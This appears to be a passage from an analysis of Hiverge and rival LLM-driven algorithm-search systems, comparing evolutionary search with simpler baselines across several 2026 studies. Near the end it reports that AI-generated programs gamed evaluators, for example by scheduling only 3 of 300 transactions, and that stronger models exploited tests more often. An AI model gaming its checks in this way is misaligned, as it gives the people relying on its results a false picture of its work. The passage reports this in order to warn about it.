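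The two companies overlap most in machine learning. Radical Ventures' *Discovery Loop* describes the company as its own first customer, which makes its work more like Hiverge's speedruns than the Airbus satellite work. But Jacobs and Dean wrote in their launch announcement that its mission also includes automating engineering. A system that can run thousands of experiments at once could presumably work on delivery routes too. Dean's investment in Hiverge suggests he found the field promising in 2025, but it doesn't stop him from competing in it.

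### Does the search machinery add anything?

If a simple procedure finds equally good programs with the same model and budget, Hiverge's private search method is worth little. Several teams tested this in 2026 with open systems, but none tested the Hive.

The simplest alternative to evolutionary search is independent sampling, in which the model writes many programs from the problem description alone and the evaluator picks the best. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have usually made this comparison unfairly, by giving both methods the same number of programs. Evolutionary prompts are longer because they include earlier programs. In the paper's tests, each program from an evolutionary search used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. Equal numbers of programs therefore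 gave evolutionary search nearly six times as many tokens.

They analysed 600 runs with GPT-5 mini, covering three evolutionary systems (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) on five tasks. This table shows how far the best evolved program beat the best independent sample, with the range across the three systems:

| Task | Lead with equal numbers of programs | Lead with equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Placing points in a triangle (the Heilbronn problem) | 31% to 33% | 23% to 28% |
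| Sending data cheaply between cloud sites | 2% to 6% | −1% to 5% |
| Packing circles in a square | 2% to 4% | 1% to 4% |
| Scheduling database transactions | 3% to 4% | 2% to 4% |
| Scheduling language models on servers | 0% | 0% |

Evolution was clearly worthwhile only on the first task, where editing a good program kept producing better ones. The figures for database transactions also depend on a careful check. Before that check, AdaEvolve's best program appeared five times as good as the best sample because it scheduled only three of the 300 transactions.

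The comparison may underestimate evolution in long searches, because by the end independent sampling had almost stopped improving on most tasks while the evolutionary systems were still improving. A 4% lead can also be worth a lot to a large company.

Xu and colleagues used tasks closer to Hiverge's market: 40 problems from AtCoder contests, in which people write programs for puzzles such as planning a patrol route. Each search had 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6 per problem and could see five practice cases. The team then scored the winning programs on hidden cases, using the contests' performance scale:

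| Search | How it uses the budget | Programs tested | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent refinement | Spends six turns writing and revising a program, then starts afresh | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve | Similar, but usually starts from the best program so far | 41 | 1,542 |
| Sequential refinement | Revises in one long chain | 36 | 1,458 |
| Best-of-N | Never revises | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Shows the model several stored programs each time | 27 | 1,402 |

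Revising a program in response to test results helped, but keeping a large store of earlier programs did not. Stored programs took up almost half of each ShinkaEvolve prompt, leaving less of the budget for new ones. In a version with 50 practice cases, ShinkaEvolve was still 108 points behind FlashEvolve even with twice as many tokens. OpenEvolve finished about 200 points behind both FlashEvolve and independent refinement.

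These results come from the team's adaptations of ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, with a budget of only about four dollars per problem. FlashEvolve, which the team designed, clearly beat best-of-N only on this benchmark and only with Claude. The evidence against large stores of programs is therefore strongest for short searches.

Two more studies support the even simpler rule of always altering the best program so far, despite the risk of getting stuck on one idea. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, compared this rule with 30 alternatives on 12 combinations of model and mathematical problem, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. No alternative was reliably better overall, and the full OpenEvolve design ranked last. The team gave each search the same number of outputs rather than the same number of tokens, which if anything favours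 designs with long prompts.

In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) used the rule with a small open model to pack 26 circles in a square. In less than five hours on eight Nvidia chips, they reached a total radius of 2.635983, slightly above AlphaEvolve's 2.635863. But on a problem about sets of whole numbers, they reached only 96% of AlphaEvolve's score.

Similarly, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared methods, giving each $20 per problem. A method that showed the model randomly chosen earlier working programs, regardless of their scores, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematical problems. Risi works at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve, so a bias against it seems unlikely.

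Some evidence favors evolution over prompting alone. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a study of programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity, evolution kept improving over 64 proposals, while prompting alone gained little after its first few attempts. However, the study matched the two methods by number of programs rather than tokens, so evolution may have had a larger token budget.

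A buyer comparing suppliers also needs more than one run from each. In an earlier study, *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that EvoX came last of three systems on the cloud data task when each had one run, but first when each had 40 runs and kept its best result.

### Letting an agent run the search

A stronger alternative gives a coding agent control of the whole search. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent decides which earlier programs to read, what experiments to run and when to change direction. The researchers compared it with systems that follow fixed or partly adaptive search rules, using the same model and budget.

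One task was to make a program run in as few cycles as possible on a simulated processor. AgentDiscover reached 1,016 cycles with $25 of Claude Opus 5. The best of the rule-based systems, EvoX, was at 1,098 after $118. On five past AtCoder contests, with $120 to $200 for each, AgentDiscover's programs would have taken first place every time, while OpenEvolve's would have placed between first and 37th.

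This is the most worrying comparison for Hiverge, because it suggests that a strong model can manage a search better than rules people wrote in advance. But how people organise the agent's work still matters. CORAL, another system in which agents run the search, reached only 1,148 cycles on the processor task, while AgentDiscover eventually reached 960, 16% fewer. AgentDiscover stores its ideas and results in a database and regularly starts a fresh agent, which can look up earlier work without inheriting the last agent's habits. Fresh starts made an improvement more likely after a long run of failures.

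Most of AgentDiscover's headline results come from single runs, but it had the best average on all nine tasks that the team repeated. A specialist could therefore do better than a customer who just asks a coding agent for a faster program. But the team has published AgentDiscover's code, so Hiverge would need something better to charge for this advantage.

### Why Hiverge could keep its customers

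Hiverge could be useful even if its search isn't the best, because someone still has to turn a company's problem into a program and a score, and this can matter more than the search that follows. Gideoni and colleagues showed this with a problem in mathematical analysis where lower numbers are better. Searching had improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then restated the problem so that the programs could consider a larger class of functions, and all three of their methods reached 0.3482 with the same $20 budget, an improvement about 20 times as large as the earlier one.

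Business problems need similar judgement. Coolblue's evaluator combined forecasts for the next seven and 28 days, and penalised underestimates because the company wanted to keep enough stock. A rival couldn't guess that choice from the finished program. Evaluators also need protection from cheating. Oved and colleagues found that three of their five public evaluators accepted programs that skipped most of the task. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* reports that stronger models exploited evaluators more often, so better models could increase the demand for people who can write good tests.

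There is good evidence that this skill is valuable, but less evidence that it would keep customers with Hiverge. The customer supplies the evaluator and data, and could take both to Google once Hiverge's engineers had helped prepare them. Hiverge would keep only its experience, which may help it set up the next routing or satellite problem faster. Connecting the Hive to a customer's systems could make leaving inconvenient, but the winning algorithm is ordinary code that keeps working without the Hive. Hiverge's best chance of repeat business is probably with problems that change and need new searches.

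Hiverge can also switch to whichever company's models are best, while AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud uses only Gemini. The choice of model can matter a lot. Under Xu and colleagues' scoring rules, best-of-N averaged 1,431 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1,578 with GPT-5.2 and 1,843 with Gemini 3 Flash, though the comparison is rough because the runs came from separate batches. With Gemini, the best and worst of five search methods were only 42 points apart.

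Google's model did best in that test, but a supplier that can use all three is safer if the ranking changes. This is an advantage only over Google, because open-source systems can use different companies' models too. A better model also makes it easier for a customer to manage without Hiverge.

Hiverge might also become better at choosing a search for each problem. Gupta and colleagues started 12 different searches and stopped the weakest at three checkpoints until one remained. This scored 85.75% on average, compared with 84.35% for five runs of the simple rule on the same budget. The gain is modest, but a company that has worked on many routing problems might know which searches to start with. Hiverge has not published evidence that the Hive learns from one customer's project to the next.

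Small contracts also matter more to a small supplier. A $500,000 project would equal more than 1% of what Hiverge has just raised, but only about 0.04% of Discovery Loop's round. Hiverge therefore has more reason to send engineers to a warehouse to learn how it works. But if every project needs that much attention, Hiverge will grow more like a consultancy than a software company.

Finally, some companies may not want to give a large AI laboratory their code. Airbus and Quantinuum both chose Hiverge, though not necessarily for its independence. Buying from Hiverge might not keep the code away from the laboratories, since the Hive has used Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. Such a customer would need a contract that limits the Hive to models such as Llama or Nemotron, running on computers the customer trusts, and would have to accept any loss in quality.
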